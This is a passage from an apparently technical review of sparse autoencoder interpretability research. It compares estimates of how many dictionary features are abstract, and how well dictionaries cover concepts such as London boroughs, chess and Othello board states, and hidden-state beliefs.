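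Other parts of the procedure make the count too high. It doesn't test paraphrases, and it doesn't assign a feature to level 1 even when a single word explains seven of the ten passages. Stricter tests can give very different results. None of Ma and colleagues' 374 candidate reasoning features survived the search for counterexamples. Those candidates weren't a random sample, so the result can't be used to correct the percentage, but it suggests that many features that look conceptual in ten passages would fail a stricter test.

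Dead features have almost no effect here. Wang and colleagues kept all 1,000 sampled features in the denominator, so a dead feature would count as a failure, but fewer than 0.025% of the features had been inactive over the previous ten million tokens, and a sample that size would contain one only about a quarter of the time. The effect would be much larger in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, where 65% of the features are dead. If 17.2% of its live features were high-level, they would make up only 6% of the whole dictionary.

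### Coverage of boroughs, cities and chemical elements

To measure coverage, researchers need a list of concepts that the model knows, so Templeton and colleagues used families of concepts with familiar members. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on its last token. Claude described what each feature responds to, and a person decided whether the description singled out the concept. A feature for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify, while one for "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not.

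Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary with 34 million features. The dictionary therefore leaves out some of the model's concepts. The true coverage could be higher if some boroughs have features that weren't among the five most active or that were described too vaguely.

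Concepts missing from an SAE's dictionary are often missing because they are rare in its training data. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. The SAE nearly always had a feature for common concepts but usually lacked one for rare concepts.

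They also found that a concept has a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The table applies this rule to the three dictionaries.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | About once in a million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | About once in 2.7 million |
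| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | About once in 12 million |

A city mentioned once in five million tokens would therefore probably have a feature in the largest dictionary but not in the other two. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require roughly a billion live features. If the rule also holds for smaller dictionaries, one with 16,384 live features would have an even chance of containing a feature for a concept mentioned about once in 16,000 tokens, and a lower chance for rarer concepts. The absence of a feature from a dictionary of that size is very weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

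We can't tell from the rule whether the relevant frequency is in the SAE's training data or the model's, because the two datasets were very similar. The rule also covers only concepts that can be found by searching for their names. A word search can't find every program containing an error, or every sentence in which the speaker feels sad. Such concepts may be common even if their names are rare, so a dictionary could include them long before it includes every London borough.

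A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of two features, one for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York state, which together identify New York City. The share of concepts with their own feature is therefore a lower limit on the share the dictionary represents.

### Board games with known latent variables

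Names are an easy case, because the model reads them in its input. To measure how well a dictionary covers latent variables, researchers need to know the variables' correct values. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models trained on records of chess and Othello games. In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and capture the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own.

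The chess and Othello models receive only lists of moves as input, not the board. Knowing where the pieces are helps in choosing a legal move, and simple classifiers can recover these positions almost perfectly from the models' activation vectors. "There is a knight on f3" is therefore a latent variable that researchers can check at every move. Chess has 768 such variables, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Othello has 128, one for each of the two disc colours on each square.

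Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after layer 6, with 4,096 or 8,192 features. Their coverage score finds the best single feature for each variable and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\;\max_{i}\;F_1(f_i, g), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

Here $G$ is the set of variables. Precision $P$ is the share of a feature's activations where the variable is true, and recall $R$ is the share of the true cases where the feature is active. A feature counts as active when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, and the researchers used the fraction that gave the best score.

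Their board-reconstruction score allows several features to represent the same variable. On 1,000 games, they found every feature with at least 95% precision for a variable. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that the variable was true whenever any of its features was active, then compared the predicted board with the real one. The table shows the best results.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
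|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifiers trained on the correct answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random model's low scores show that features for individual moves can't explain the trained models' results. Unlike the interpretability scores in an earlier section, these scores clearly separate trained models from random ones.

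Coverage is an average over variables, so a value of 0.48 could come from a perfect feature for about half of them or a mediocre feature for each. It therefore can't be read as the fraction of variables that have a feature. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many variables are divided among narrower features. For example, if four features each respond to a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and to nothing else, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its $F_1$ is 0.4. Coverage for this variable would be 0.4, even though the four features together would reconstruct it perfectly.

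A high reconstruction score is possible without a separate concept for every square. A feature for a familiar chess opening would reveal the positions of many pieces, and it might recognise the opening by its sequence of moves. This explanation is less plausible for Othello, because the Othello model learned from random legal games, in which long sequences rarely repeat. Its reconstruction score is nevertheless higher.

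Some of the chess features are also more general than piece positions. One responds when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand. Another responds when a piece moves to block a diagonal check and then can't move away without exposing the king. But Karvonen and colleagues note that many features reflect only surface properties, such as the presence of certain tokens. They don't give a percentage, so these experiments measure coverage but not the share of features that are abstract.

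Coverage also depends heavily on the SAE. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared eight designs on layer 5 of the Othello model. All had 8,192 features and similar sparsity, with 184 to 260 features active per move, yet their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Design may not explain the whole range, because five of the SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues and the other three were trained differently. Cao and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues that, according to its title, found only 9 of 180 board-state features in the Othello model. That much lower figure counts successes, while the coverage score gives credit for partial matches. On artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues also found that recovery ranged from 7% to 43% depending on the design.

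### Beliefs about hidden states

A latent variable may also be continuous. Suppose a process with three hidden states produces a sequence of tokens, and an observer sees only the tokens. The observer can never be sure of the current state, but might assign the three states probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Any set of three probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Earlier studies found that transformers trained on such sequences arrange their activation vectors in this kind of triangle.

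A single feature can't represent every position in a triangle, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for groups of features. Each token in the test model's training data combined the outputs of five independent processes. Levinson trained SAEs with 256 features and grouped features whose decoder directions lay close to a common low-dimensional space.

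With the best settings, a different group corresponded to each of the five processes, so the dictionary recovered all five by that count. The groups explained only 61% of the variance in the correct beliefs on average, from 31% for one process to 89% for another. Levinson tried 13 sparsity levels and reported the best outcome, which also favors a high result.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) reports a less favorable result for transformers with known hidden states, where using an SAE did not make it easier to recover how the process moves from one state to another.

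Levinson then applied the grouping method to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using an SAE with 16,384 features. No list of correct hidden states exists for ordinary text, so Levinson tested whether the position within a group's triangle or tetrahedron predicted the next token better than the group's best single feature did. Of 13 promising groups, five passed on at least one of two sets of examples. One seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third person.

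The evidence that these groups are special is weak. None of the three control groups of random features passed according to the reported scores, but one did according to their caption. Even if none passed, three controls are very few. If random groups passed as often as the selected ones (5 in 13), all three would still fail 23% of the time. For the group with the strongest predictions, the best single feature also did nearly as well as the whole group, explaining 54% of the variance compared with 61%.

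The five groups contain at most 86 features, or 0.5% of the dictionary. Levinson searched for only one geometric arrangement and deliberately excluded variables that a single direction could represent, so this figure doesn't estimate how much of the dictionary is abstract.

### Counting features, activations or variance

Even with a perfect judge, the fraction would depend on what is counted. A hypothetical dictionary might have 1,000 features with perpendicular directions of length one, where each feature has a fixed strength whenever it is active.

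| Kind of feature | Number | Share of tokens on which each is active | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 170 | 3% | 1 |
| Token-level | 820 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Dense | 10 | 35% | 1 |

On an average token, 170 × 0.03 = 5.1 abstract features are active, along with 4.1 token-level features and 3.5 dense ones, so abstract features account for 5.1 of 12.7 activations. A feature that is active on a share $q$ of tokens with strength $s$ contributes $s^2 q(1-q)$ to the variance of the reconstruction, a measure that favors strong features. Adding up the contributions for each kind of feature gives the following shares.

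| Unit of counting | Abstract | Token-level | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 17% | 82% | 1% |
| Activations | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Variance of the reconstruction | 11% | 84% | 5% |

The same dictionary is thus 17%, 40% or 11% abstract, depending on whether one measures by features, activations or variance. The share of features, which Wang and colleagues used, is the chance that a feature picked at random is abstract. The share of activations is the proportion of abstract features one would expect in a list of those active on a passage. The share of variance measures how much of the model's activity the abstract features reconstruct, but not how much they affect its output.

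Measuring the abstract fraction as a share of variance also requires accounting for reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. The dictionaries therefore leave up to 35% unexplained, and classifying all their features would not show whether that part is abstract.

Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Concepts*, give a figure based on active features. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a multilingual version of DistilBERT, a small language model, then trained the model and the SAE's encoder further for document search. They ran 2,048 documents through the system in seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian. On average, 163 features were active on a document, and 11.5 of these, or 7%, were active in all seven versions.

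This requirement is strict, because a feature that is inactive in just one of the seven languages is excluded. If a feature active on the original had an independent 64% chance of being active on each of the six translations, it would be active on all of them only about 7% of the time. The low figure is therefore compatible with much higher overlap between any two languages. But a comparison system that used ordinary vocabulary tokens instead of SAE features also shared 8.6 of its 180 active terms (5%) across all seven languages. Names and numbers may account for part of the overlap in both systems. Zong and colleagues conclude that many of the features remain specific to a language.

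### Which estimates are comparable

The table brings together the main estimates. It includes the GPT-2 counts of token-level features, which measure nearly the opposite of abstractness.

| Source | Model and layer | Dictionary size | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, layer 21 | 65,536 | Share of features with a concept in at least six of ten passages and no sufficient surface rule | 17.2% (BatchTopK), 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |
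| Dooms and Wilhelm | GPT-2 small, several layers | 24,576 per layer | Share of features that reconstruct common tokens or token pairs | 35–45% (tokens), almost 70% (pairs) |
| Zong and colleagues | Multilingual DistilBERT, last layer | 65,536 | Share of a document's active features that are active in all seven languages | 7% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 34 million (12 million live) | Share of London boroughs with a feature | About 60% |
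| Karvonen and colleagues | Chess and Othello models, layer 6 | 4,096 or 8,192 | Average $F_1$ of the best feature for each piece and square | 0.48 (chess), 0.52 (Othello) |
| Levinson | Small test model, layer 1 | 256 | Variance in known beliefs explained by groups of features | 61% |

The safest comparisons are within a study, where the definition stays the same. For example, BatchTopK and Mean-Chunk differ only in how they were trained. The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries can be compared by size, and the board-game results can be compared between trained and random models.

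Comparisons between rows are much less reliable. The 17% for Qwen and the almost 70% for GPT-2 small don't together establish that most of the remaining features are tied to short phrases, because GPT-2 small is a far smaller and older model and the two definitions can overlap. A feature for "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" might count as a concept in one study and as token reconstruction in the other. The results for London boroughs (about 60%) and chess pieces (0.48) measure different things despite looking similar, since the first is a count of names and the second is an average score for latent variables.

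The best available estimate for standard SAEs on a fairly recent language model is therefore Wang and colleagues' finding that about one feature in six is abstract, which comes from one layer of one model. Researchers could improve on this estimate by applying the surface-form and cue-word tests to a random sample of live features. If they also recorded how often and how strongly each sampled feature is active, they could calculate abstract features' share of activations and of variance.
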